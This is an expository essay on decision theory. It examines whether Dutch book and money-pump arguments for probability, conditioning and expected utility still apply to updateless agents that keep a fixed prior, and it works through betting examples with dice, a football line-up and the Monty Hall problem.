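# Dutch book arguments for expected utility, and whether they hold for agents that do not update

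## Bets, lotteries, plans and what it means not to update

Dutch book arguments and money-pump arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Both try to show that some pattern of belief or preference is irrational because an agent with that pattern will accept bets or trades that leave it worse off than it had to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey made the point about beliefs only in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Later writers used arguments of the same form to defend rules about how beliefs should change with evidence, and eventually the rule that a rational agent maximises expected utility.

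Several of these arguments involve an agent that chooses, learns something, and then chooses again. They rest on the assumption that the agent stops giving weight to possibilities ruled out by what it has learned. But some agents, at least in theory, keep giving weight to those possibilities. What do the arguments prove about them?

### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The usual way to make the number precise is to read it as a price. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek says that an agent has credence *p* in a claim when it values a bet at *p* times *S*, where the bet pays *S* if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. If your credence in heads is ½, a bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 50 cents to you. You will gladly buy it for less or sell it for more, and at exactly 50 cents you are indifferent between buying and selling.

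This is an idealisation, because it assumes that each extra dollar matters as much as the last. Hájek points out that someone who needs $1 for the bus home may sensibly gamble at odds that have little to do with their beliefs. For now, suppose that the sums are small and that nobody has a special need for a particular amount.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at its own prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. They will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so they spend $1.20 to get $1, and the bookmaker can arrange this without knowing anything about the weather.

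Conditioning is a rule for changing credences. An agent's prior is the set of credences it holds before the evidence in question arrives. On learning *E*, and nothing stronger than *E*, an agent that conditions moves its credence in *H* to

P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*),

where both numbers come from the prior. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and announces that the result is even. The prior credence in a six was 1/6 and the prior credence in an even number was 1/2, so the new credence in a six is 1/3. The agent has struck out the three odd results and scaled up the remaining three until they sum to 1.

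Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist, used conditional bets to give the same ratio a meaning even before anyone makes an announcement. A conditional bet on a six, given an even number, pays $1 on a six and nothing on a two or a four, and the seller refunds the price if the number is odd. Its fair price today is 1/3 of a dollar. Conditioning therefore amounts to paying the same price for a plain bet on a six, once the agent knows the number is even, as the agent would pay now for the conditional bet. A Dutch book against someone who plans to pay a different price needs bets at two times and a rule for placing them that is available from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "Dutch strategy" arguments.

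### Lotteries, utility and independence

Credences cover what an agent believes. Expected utility theory adds what it wants. An outcome, as Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines it, is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A lottery (Gustafsson's word is "prospect") is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, for instance a one-in-two chance of $3 million and otherwise nothing. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

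EU(*L*) = Σ P(*o*) · u(*o*), summed over the outcomes *o* of *L*.

An agent can be cautious about money and still maximize expected utility. Suppose it assigns utility 0 to getting nothing, 0.7 to $1 million and 1 to $3 million. A sure $1 million then has expected utility 0.7, and an even chance of $3 million or nothing has expected utility 0.5. The agent takes the sure million, although the gamble pays $1.5 million on average.

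The standard treatment derives utilities from an agent's preferences between lotteries. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, also likes *A* at least as much as *C*. Continuity rules out infinite gaps in value between outcomes. Someone violates it if they prefer two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would accept no chance of death, however small, for the second bar.

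The fourth axiom, independence, matters most for what follows. It requires that, for any *C* and any probability *p* greater than zero, an agent prefers *A* to *B* exactly when it prefers a *p* chance of *A*, otherwise *C*, to a *p* chance of *B*, otherwise *C*. The forum post *Money pumping* describes this as the idea that lotteries can be considered in isolation from each other. *C* is the same on both sides, so it should not affect the comparison.

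Many people's preferences violate independence. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they do not want to risk ending up with nothing, but who also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now they might end up with nothing either way. The second pair of options comes from keeping each option in the first pair with probability 2/3 and giving nothing otherwise. The sure million becomes a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the one-in-two chance of $3 million becomes a one-in-three chance. This change reverses the person's preference, which independence does not allow.

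No choice of utilities fits this pattern of preferences. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than half that of $3 million, and the second requires it to be less than half.

### Paying for what you could have kept

Gustafsson opens with a story set in 1955. A professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A, which leaves her with her original contract and $60 poorer.

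This is a money pump: a sequence of choices in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson adds a condition, which is that the agent knows the whole sequence in advance. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. The dean's scheme looks weaker once the condition is in place, because a professor who sees all three offers coming may refuse the second. (Gustafsson constructs other schemes that catch her anyway.)

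Dutch book and money pump arguments start from different faults in an agent and support different conclusions, although writers use the names loosely and some treat the Dutch book as a special case of the money pump. A Dutch book exploits an agent's betting prices to guarantee a loss however the bets turn out, whereas a money pump exploits its preferences and, in the professor's case, involves no uncertainty.

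| Argument | Fault in the agent | Rule it is meant to support |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch book, all bets at one time | Credences that break the laws of probability | Credences should be probabilities |
| Dutch book, bets at different times | A plan to revise credences by some other rule than conditioning | Credences should change by conditioning |
| Money pump | Preferences that break an axiom such as transitivity or independence | Preferences should fit expected utility |

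A proof that incoherent bettors lose money does not show that anyone should maximise expected utility. That conclusion needs the axioms on preference. Money-pump arguments are meant to defend those axioms, but some are weaker than others. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump.

Both kinds of loss involve dominance. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. A ticket that pays $10 if it rains and $5 otherwise dominates a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and $4 otherwise. Refusing every bet in a Dutch book dominates accepting them all, because refusing leaves the agent better off in every state.

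### Trees, plans and policies

Arguments about choices over time use decision trees. A tree has choice nodes, where the agent acts, and chance nodes, where something outside the agent's control determines which branch follows. The professor's tree has three choice nodes in a row, one for each offer, and refusing an offer ends the dealing. A tree for the die would begin with a chance node that splits into "even" and "odd", with a choice on each branch.

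Gustafsson assumes that how an agent should choose at a node in a decision tree depends only on the part of the tree still reachable from that node. He calls this decision-tree separability. Many authors call it "consequentialism", but that word has too many other uses. An agent that chooses separably and has heard "even" ignores the "odd" branch and everything it would have done there.

Conditioning concerns an agent's credences, while separability concerns which parts of the problem may bear on its choice. An agent that conditions gives the odd results probability zero, but it could still choose non-separably by keeping to an earlier plan because the plan was best at the outset. This is called resolute choice. A resolute professor could decide at the start to turn down every offer, and then turn down even the ones she finds tempting when they arrive.

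An agent is dynamically consistent when it always does what it earlier planned to do. People often fail at this. Most people offered a choice between $100 in a year and $200 one week after that would plan to wait for the $200, but some of them will take the $100 when the day comes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the work on this subject has appeared, uses a similar example to introduce the problem that the theory is meant to solve.

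A policy is a complete plan that specifies an act for every observation the agent might make, including observations it never makes. The same entry gives an example in which an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies. "Always take $10" earns $10, "always take $20" earns $20, and both mixed policies earn nothing. The value of taking $20 on heads therefore depends on what the agent would do on tails, which makes it hard to value the act by itself.

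### Two agents that never condition

"It never conditions its prior" could describe two very different agents, and much of what follows depends on the distinction. In the die example, someone rolls the die, announces "even" or "odd", and then offers a bet that pays $1 on a six, at a price of 25 cents.

One agent keeps the same betting prices whatever it hears. It prices the bet at 16.7 cents both before and after the roll. If the announcement is "even", it refuses to pay 25 cents for a bet that would then win one time in three. If the announcement is "odd", it would still pay 16 cents for a bet that cannot win. A bookmaker who trades with it both before and after the announcement can therefore make a certain profit.

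The other agent also keeps its prior, but it chooses in advance how to act on each thing it might hear. Buying only on "even" costs 25 cents half the time and wins $1 one time in six, for an average gain of about 4.2 cents. Buying every time loses 8.3 cents on average, buying only on "odd" loses 12.5, and never buying gains nothing. The agent therefore buys on "even" and refuses on "odd", exactly as an agent that conditions would. The two also agree at other prices. At a price of *c* dollars, buying on "even" has a prior expected value of 1/6 − *c*/2, which is positive whenever *c* is below 1/3, the credence that conditioning would have produced.

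An updateless agent ranks whole policies by its fixed prior, follows the best one, and never conditions on evidence. Someone watching it bet on dice would think it had updated, even though its credence in a six had stayed at 1/6. Wei Dai first described updateless decision theory in a 2009 post, "Towards a New Decision Theory".

An updateless agent can behave differently from one that conditions and then chooses afresh when an act on one branch affects what happens on another. LessWrong describes Alice, who says that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs Alice $50 and hunting Bob down costs her another $100. Bob steals with probability 0.05 from people who carry out such threats, and with probability 0.9 from people who do not. Under the prior, carrying out the threat has an expected cost of 0.05 × $150, or $7.50, while letting the theft go has an expected cost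 of 0.9 × $50, or $45. Now suppose Bob has stolen. If Alice conditions on the theft and chooses afresh, she lets it go, because hunting him down would only lose her another $100. If she is updateless, she goes after him, because she still counts the many possible worlds in which her policy deters him from stealing.

The calculations above all used average dollars, and LessWrong also defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility. But being updateless does not by itself require an agent to maximize expected utility. The prior turns each policy into a lottery over outcomes, and an agent might rank those lotteries in a way that violates independence. Showing that this would be irrational takes an argument, and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, doubts that the existing ones are enough. In a comment on the LessWrong post *why the focus on expected utility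 maximisers*, he wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies that an agent, on making an observation, stops caring about the worlds in which the observation went differently.

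## The sure-loss argument for having probabilities at all

An agent whose credences in a claim and its negation add up to more than 1 loses money by buying bets on both at prices it considers fair. If the credences add up to less than 1, it loses money by selling both bets. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in *H* and 0.4 in not-*H*. A bookmaker offers it 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if *H* is true, and another 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if *H* is false. The agent considers both prices fair and sells. It takes in 80 cents and must pay out $1 whether *H* is true or false, so it loses 20 cents.

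| What the agent sells | *H* true | *H* false |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ticket on *H* | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Only the ticket on not-*H* | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Both tickets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Neither ticket | $0 | $0 |

Ramsey and de Finetti independently arrived at the idea that credences should obey the laws of probability because anyone who breaks them is open to losses of this kind. Ramsey's 1926 paper was not published until 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti had written out his theory by 1928. Gillies's *The subjective theory* gives an elementary proof of their result, based largely on de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

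### Getting an honest price

Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Bets are a natural way to measure this because a bet is a simple act with a number attached. He also considered using the strength of the feeling that goes with a belief, but rejected this because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. For example, people eat bread without any strong feeling that it isn't poisoned.

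The number must reflect what the agent actually believes, though. In Gillies's version, a psychologist, Ms A, asks Mr B to name a price *q* for a bet on some event. She chooses the stake *S*, which may be positive or negative, only after he has named the price. Mr B pays her *qS* and receives *S* if the event happens, so a negative stake makes him the seller. He would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know which he will be doing, he does best to name the price he thinks is fair.

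Now let Mr B name prices *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ for *n* events, exactly one of which must happen. If Ms A puts the same stake *S* on each, then whichever event happens she gains

*S* × (*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ − 1).

She picks a positive stake when the prices add up to more than 1 and a negative stake when they add up to less. With prices of 0.4 and 0.4 and a stake of −1, she gains 0.2. She gains nothing only when the prices add up to 1.

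The general rule is additivity: if *H*₁ and *H*₂ cannot both be true, the credence in "*H*₁ or *H*₂" should equal the sum of the credences in each. Write *Q* for the agent's prices, and suppose that *Q*(*H*₁ or *H*₂) is too low. The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on *H*₁ and a ticket on *H*₂, and buys from it a ticket on "*H*₁ or *H*₂". If one of the two claims is true, the agent collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. If neither is true, no ticket pays. The agent's net result is the same in every case:

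*Q*(*H*₁ or *H*₂) − *Q*(*H*₁) − *Q*(*H*₂),

which is negative. An agent that gives two rival candidates a credence of 0.3 each, and gives "one of those two will win" only 0.5, loses 10 cents however the election goes. If the price of the combined ticket is too high instead, the bookmaker reverses every trade.

The other laws are easier to justify. An agent with a negative credence would pay someone to take a ticket that can only lose the agent more money. An agent that prices a certain truth below $1 will sell a ticket for less than the $1 it is certain to pay out.

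De Finetti's conditional bets, in which the seller refunds the price if the condition fails, extend the argument to conditional credences. Take the die again, and suppose that an agent charges 50 cents for a ticket on "even" and 33.3 cents for a ticket on a six that it will refund if the number is odd. Its price for a plain ticket on a six ought to be the product, 16.7 cents, but suppose it is 20 cents. The bookmaker sells the agent the plain ticket, buys the conditional ticket from it, and also buys a third of a ticket on "even". The agent pays 20 cents and takes in 50. If the number is odd, it refunds 33.3 cents. If the number is two or four, it pays out 33.3 cents on the "even" ticket. If the number is six, it pays out the same amount, and the two tickets on a six cancel. The agent loses 3.3 cents whatever the number. All three trades take place before the roll, so the argument ties an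 agent's conditional prices to its plain ones whether or not it ever changes a credence. To show that the agent should later adopt the conditional price as its plain price, a bookmaker needs bets placed at two times.

### Why probabilities are safe

The threat of a sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability only if obeying them removes the threat. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to either side if the prices obey those laws.

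If exactly one of *n* events must happen, and the agent's prices for them are nonnegative and sum to 1, the bookmaker cannot gain in every case. When her gain in each case is multiplied by the agent's price for that case, the results add up to zero, whatever stakes she chose. If every gain were positive, the total would be positive too, because no price is negative and at least one is positive. For example, if an agent's prices are 0.4 for *H* and 0.6 for not-*H*, the bookmaker might buy a $10 ticket on *H* for $4 and a $5 ticket on not-*H* for $3. She gains $3 if *H* is true and loses $2 if it is false, and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.

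The theorem covers a narrow class of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people whose credences obey the basic laws of probability can still be vulnerable to other Dutch books, some of which exploit how they expect their credences to change.

The agent that sells both tickets for 80 cents would also buy both at that price, and be certain to make 20 cents. Alan Hájek calls this the "Czech Book Argument" and asks why a possible sure gain doesn't count in favour of incoherent credences if a possible sure loss counts against them. He answers by having agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 will then buy the two tickets at 30 and 50 cents, and make the same sure 20 cents. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, but only incoherent agents are exposed to a sure loss.

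### What the argument takes for granted

The simplest assumption is that value is linear in the stakes. This is more plausible when the stakes are small, but Ramsey saw that people are reluctant to bother with very small bets. Gillies thinks there is usually a sensible range in between, and he prefers to use money because he does not believe anyone can construct a measure of utility. De Finetti, by contrast, wrote in a 1964 note to his 1937 paper that his formulation would be better if it dealt with expected utilities, as Ramsey's had.

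Even with linear value, it isn't obvious that an agent with credence 0.4 in *H* and 0.4 in not-*H* should sell a ticket on *H* for 40 cents. Selling it loses 60 cents if *H* is true and gains 40 cents if it is false. The usual calculation weights the loss by 0.4 and the gain by 1 − 0.4, which gives zero. If the agent instead weights each result by its actual credence, selling is worth −0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = −8 cents, and it refuses. By that method its fair price for either ticket is 50 cents, so it would sell the pair for a dollar, pay out a dollar, and lose nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general point to Brian Hedden (2013), who uses the name "Negation Coherence" for the hidden assumption that the credence in not-*H* is 1 minus the credence in *H*. The usual rule for pricing bets therefore contains part of what the argument sets out to prove, and the agent in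 the opening example violates that part.

The most important assumption here is what philosophers call the package principle, that bets that are fair singly are fair together. The bookmaker needs the agent to make two or three trades, but the argument shows only that each is fair by itself. Henry Kyburg objected to the principle in 1978, and Frederic Schick raised the same objection in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). Consider a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might accept either of two $2 bets that could win them the price of a newspaper, but refuse to make both, because losing both would mean walking home. They consider each bet fair by itself, but making one changes what the other is worth to them.

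One way to fix this is to let the bets pay in utility instead of dollars, so that the payoffs already reflect how much the last $2 matters to the agent. But this requires assuming that utilities add up across bets, whatever else the agent holds, and Schick denied that they do.

An agent that maximises the expected value of its winnings satisfies the package principle, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Agents that violate independence often do not. The person in Gustafsson's example, who fears ending up with nothing, might pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on *H* alone or for a ticket on not-*H* alone, but be willing to pay 95 cents for both, since together they guarantee a dollar. The package principle rules out this pattern, but we still need an argument that the pattern is irrational. A sure-loss argument that starts from the package principle assumes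 this without showing it, so it cannot serve as the first stage of a proof that rational agents maximise expected utility.

### A fault the bookmaker only exposes

On another reading of the argument, the sure loss only illustrates a fault that is there whether or not the person bets. Ramsey wrote that a person who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how someone described the options, which would be absurd. On this reading, it doesn't matter that anyone can avoid a Dutch book by declining to bet, or that few people ever meet a bookmaker who knows their credences.

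Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency": giving two different values to the same thing at the same time. The agent that sold its two tickets for 80 cents had sold a certain dollar. The bookmaker buys at the agent's low price and can sell back at the high one. Armendt does not claim that the inconsistency makes the agent crazy, or even that the agent should always avoid it. A large enough prize for being inconsistent might outweigh the fault, but it would still be a fault.

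This reading deals well with the complaint that there are no cunning bookmakers, but it has trouble with some of the other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and is less than certain of it. If they sell a $1 ticket on the theorem for 95 cents, they are bound to lose 5 cents. The loss comes from their ignorance of some difficult mathematics, not from valuing anything in two ways.

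Additivity causes a different problem. A ticket on *H*₁ and a ticket on *H*₂ together pay exactly what a ticket on "*H*₁ or *H*₂" pays. But the agent contradicts itself only if its price for the pair is the sum of its prices for each, so the charge of inconsistency also relies on the package principle. Armendt recognises this as the important objection that remains once the sure loss is treated as only an illustration.

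### A twin who cares only about the deal in hand

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tries to avoid the assumptions about money by moving them to someone else. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018) he takes an arbitrary person X whose credences break the laws of probability. X may not care about money at all. He then imagines a possible person Y who has exactly the same credences, always maximises expected utility, and cares only about the money she will make on whichever deal is in front of her. A bookmaker offers Y the right series of bets, and she takes them all. The argument has five premises:

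1. If the laws of probability bind those credences that betting does not disturb, they bind all credences.
2. If X's beliefs are rational, so are Y's.
3. It is irrational for Y to make choices that together guarantee a loss she could have avoided.
4. An irrational choice comes from irrational beliefs, from irrational desires, or from a failure to maximise expected utility.
5. Y's desires, although strange, are not irrational.

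Y maximises expected utility by stipulation, so the fault must lie in her beliefs, which X shares. The restriction to undisturbed credences deals with claims such as "I will not buy any bets today". A person may be nearly sure of that, but would be foolish to pay 90 cents for a ticket on it, because buying the ticket makes it false.

The argument does not have to assume that X ought to maximise expected utility or value each extra unit of money equally. It needs only the weaker assumption that doing so would not make a person's beliefs less rational. The rest of the argument relies on the division between belief and desire, of which Schwarz is fairly confident.

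Schwarz is less convinced that Y's choices are irrational, and he is right to doubt it. Y does not care about her total. She wanted to do well on each deal taken alone, and by her own standards she did. If she cared about the total, the loss would clearly be a failure, but then she would have no reason to accept each bet in isolation. Schwarz notes that Brian Skyrms solved this problem in 1993 for the argument about conditioning, but that the solution does not carry over to additivity.

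Hedden's point is a problem for this argument too. Schwarz gives Y a utility for each net result of buying a ticket at price *x*: 1 − *x* if she wins and −*x* if she does not. With a credence of 0.4 in *H* and 0.4 in not-*H*, buying is worth 0.4(1 − *x*) − 0.4*x*, which is zero when *x* is 50 cents. So Y sells at 40 cents only if her way of calculating expected utility treats her credence in not-*H* as 0.6.

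### A fixed prior and a whole package

The bets so far are all made at a single time, before anyone learns anything, so refusing to update does not protect an agent from a Dutch book. An agent that never conditions its prior still has that prior. If it prices every bet separately and trades at those prices, its prior must be additive or it will lose money.

But an updateless agent ranks whole policies, and a policy covers every bet the agent expects to be offered. With the two tickets, it compares the overall results of the four options in the table. Selling neither ticket dominates selling both, so the agent refuses to sell the pair, whatever it would have charged for either ticket alone. Spreading the offers over an afternoon doesn't help the bookmaker, as long as the agent knows from the start which offers are coming.

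We may then learn little about the agent's prior from the price it would charge for a single ticket. Suppose that it has credence ½ in *H* and likes to gamble, so that gaining 40 cents adds one unit of utility and losing 60 cents takes one unit away. If it is offered only the ticket on *H*, it will sell for as little as 40 cents, because ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0. The same holds for the ticket on not-*H*. Its two selling prices add up to 80 cents although its credences add up to 1, yet it will never sell the pair for 80 cents. Someone who read its credences off those prices would wrongly conclude that it is incoherent.

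An agent can even avoid dominated packages without having probabilities. One example is an agent that always chooses the package whose worst result is best, and breaks ties by comparing the best results. When the results depend only on whether *H* is true, it never chooses a dominated package. It will pay nothing for a ticket on *H* alone or a ticket on not-*H* alone, because either might be worthless, but it will buy the two together for 95 cents. No number between 0 and 1 represents how likely it thinks *H* is, yet a bookmaker cannot make a sure profit from it.

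If an agent treats its bets as one package, the one-time Dutch book argument rules out only dominated packages. Calling the agent's prior a probability requires a further argument. One could add the premise that the agent values each bet separately and in proportion to the stake, but that premise is part of expected utility theory. Or one could derive the prior from the agent's ranking of whole policies, much as Ramsey derived credences from preferences between options, but his derivation starts from axioms about rational preference that also need a defence. Abraham Wald's theorem about undominated decision rules supports a prior better, because it applies directly to complete plans.

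## The sure-loss argument for conditioning on evidence

Bets placed before any evidence arrives can constrain how an agent's price for *H* conditional on *E* relates to its other prices, but they do not constrain its price for *H* after it learns *E*. The philosopher David Lewis devised an argument that also covers the later price. Paul Teller published it in 1973, and Lewis's own text came out only in 1999.

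Let *H* be the claim that a football team will win on Saturday, and *E* the claim that its best striker will play. The club announces the line-up an hour before the match. On Friday an agent has these credences:

| | Team wins | Team does not win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striker plays | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Striker does not play | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Its credence in a win is 0.5, and its credence in a win given that the striker plays is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If it conditions, it will raise its price for a $1 ticket on a win from 50 cents to 80 when it sees the striker in the line-up. Suppose that it plans to leave the price at 50. A bookmaker who knows this makes three trades with it:

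1. On Friday she sells it a ticket on a win, conditional on the striker playing, for 80 cents. She will refund the price if the striker does not play.
2. On Friday she also sells it a ticket that pays 30 cents if the striker plays, for 15 cents.
3. If the striker is in the line-up on Saturday, she buys a plain ticket on a win from the agent for 50 cents.

The agent considers each trade fair at the time. If the striker does not play, the agent gets its 80 cents back and loses the 15 cents it paid for the second ticket. If she does play, the agent has paid 95 cents on Friday and collects 30 cents on the second ticket and 50 cents from the sale, so it again loses 15 cents. The result of the match makes no difference, because if the team wins, the agent collects $1 on the first ticket and pays out $1 on the one it sold.

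The first and third trades together lose the agent 30 cents whenever the striker plays, since it buys at 80 and sells at 50. The second trade spreads that loss evenly over both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general formula for the loss:

[P(*H* given *E*) − later price of *H*] × P(*E*).

An agent that planned to raise its price only to 60 cents would lose 10 cents. If it planned to raise its price too far, to 90 cents, the bookmaker would reverse the first and third trades. The agent would sell the bookmaker the conditional ticket for 80 cents, buy a ticket paying 10 cents on the striker for 5 cents, and buy the plain ticket for 90 cents if the striker played, losing 5 cents in every case. The bookmaker has nothing to exploit only if the later price is 80 cents. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that an agent that conditions is safe from books of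 this kind.

### Three agents and the same offers

An agent whose prices never change makes all three trades. An agent that conditions will take the two Friday tickets, which are fair, but on Saturday it won't sell a ticket for 50 cents when it now values that ticket at 80. It keeps its conditional ticket, and whether it gains or loses depends on the match.

An updateless agent is also willing to take the Friday tickets. It judges the Saturday sale as part of a policy, using the credences it had on Friday. Selling for 50 cents if the striker plays would bring in 50 cents half the time, and would cost $1 whenever the striker plays and the team wins:

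0.5 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.15.

The sale loses 15 cents on average, so the agent refuses it.

| | Striker plays, team wins | Striker plays, team does not win | Striker does not play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that conditions | +35¢ | −65¢ | −15¢ |
| Agent with fixed prices | −15¢ | −15¢ | −15¢ |
| Updateless agent | +35¢ | −65¢ | −15¢ |

Weighted by the prior, the first and third rows average zero.

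The agent with fixed prices reckons that selling a ticket costs it 50 cents on average, but it will sell only if the striker plays, and the team wins in four-fifths of those cases. As in the die example, the updateless agent takes this into account without revising anything, because its prior already contains a credence of 0.4 that the striker plays and the team wins. If the bookmaker offered *c* dollars for the ticket, selling would be worth 0.5*c* − 0.4 under the prior, which is positive only when *c* is above 0.8. An agent that conditions would insist on the same price. (The best policy usually matches conditioning in this way, though there are exceptions.)

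The bookmaker gains nothing by making her offer less predictable. Suppose the agent thinks the offer will come with probability *q* when the striker plays, and that its arrival gives no further information about the match. Planning to accept is then worth −0.15*q*, so an agent whose policy covers the offer will still refuse it.

### An agent with no rule

The bookmaker chose 30 cents for the second ticket because she knew that the agent's later price would be 50. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, pointed out in 1989 that her profit is guaranteed only if the agent commits in advance to a particular way of violating the rule. Suppose she guesses 50 cents, but the agent values a ticket on a win at 90 after seeing the line-up. If she still buys the ticket, the agent gains 25 cents overall.

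According to Kvanvig's *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, van Fraassen holds that anyone who follows a rule for changing beliefs must follow a Bayesian one, but that a person can be rational without following any rule. In a 1999 abstract in *Selected Papers on Epistemology*, van Fraassen describes conditioning as correct under special conditions, which hold in scientific experiments but are "hardly universal". Kvanvig argues that van Fraassen's case against non-Bayesian rules is unsound, and that the view that a person can be rational without a rule faces a fatal dilemma, because new information can undermine conclusions that earlier information supported.

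However, an agent can be vulnerable without a firm commitment. Suppose it gives credence 0.4 to the claim that the striker will play and that its price for a win will then be 50 cents. Suppose also that, on Friday, it thinks a win 80% likely if both things happen. The bookmaker can make the 80-cent ticket conditional on both, sell the agent a 12-cent ticket that pays 30 cents if both happen, and buy the plain ticket from the agent for 50 cents if they do. The agent loses 12 cents in every case. It can escape only by having no definite credence about how it will react, so the argument applies only to agents that can predict their own reactions at least roughly.

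The bookmaker also needs to know what the agent might learn. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, states the assumptions that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true and that the agent never mistakes which one. The line-up satisfies the first assumption, because the striker either is on it or isn't. Gallow showed in 2019 that even an agent that conditions can lose money when more than one of the possible pieces of evidence can be true at once.

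The Monty Hall problem illustrates this. A prize lies behind one of three doors, and you have picked door 2. The host, who knows where the prize is, will open an empty door from the other two, choosing at random if both are empty. If you treat the evidence as only "the prize is not behind door 1" or "the prize is not behind door 3", conditioning on either raises your credence in door 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket from you for 33 cents beforehand that pays $1 if the prize is behind door 2, and sell it back to you for 50 cents afterwards, whichever door the host opens. You avoid this loss by conditioning on which door the host opened. He opens only one, and your credence in door 2 stays at 1/3. An updateless agent avoids the loss by noticing that paying 50 cents whichever door he opens means always buying a ticket that wins one time in three.

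### Trusting your later self

The 12-cent book works because the agent trusts its Friday opinion over the one it may hold on Saturday. Even on the supposition that the striker plays and its later credence in a win is 0.5, its present credence in a win is 0.8. In 1984 van Fraassen used bets of this kind to argue for a principle he called Reflection. If P₀ stands for your credences now and P₁ for your credences at some later time, it requires that

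P₀(*H*, given that P₁(*H*) = *r*) = *r*.

In other words, you should treat your later self as an expert, so your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. An agent that conditions satisfies this in the football example. Its later credence in a win will be 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and these average to its present credence of 0.5.

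But we sometimes have good reason not to trust our later selves. David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it tonight, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. W. J. Talbott gives a more ordinary case. You are eating spaghetti, as you do at one dinner in ten, and you know that in a year you will have forgotten this meal. Your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1, so Reflection requires it to be 0.1 now, while you are eating it.

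A bookmaker can make money from the forgetful diner by selling them a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if they eat spaghetti tonight, then buying it back a year later for 10 cents. The diner loses 89 cents whatever they ate, yet it would be odd to call them irrational for forgetting a dinner. Van Fraassen (1995) compares most of the critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. Van Fraassen's answer to the critics does not rely on Dutch books.

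Christensen criticises the betting arguments for both Reflection and conditioning in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991). One partner in a couple might have a credence of 0.8 that it will rain, and the other a credence of 0.5. A bookmaker who sells the first a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 80 cents, and buys the same kind of ticket from the second for 50 cents, takes 30 cents from the household whether or not it rains. Neither partner has necessarily made a mistake. Christensen thinks the same is true of one person at two times, and that believing something today and doubting it tomorrow is no more inconsistent than disagreeing with someone else.

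Briggs replies that we need more coherence between our earlier and later selves than between two people, since otherwise we could not reason or plan. This requirement lets people change their minds, but rules out policies for changing beliefs that make no sense given what they believe now. The couple's case supports the reply once they start to plan together. If they agreed on Friday to buy at 80 and sell at 50 from a shared account, the plan would be foolish even though there would still be nothing wrong with their disagreeing.

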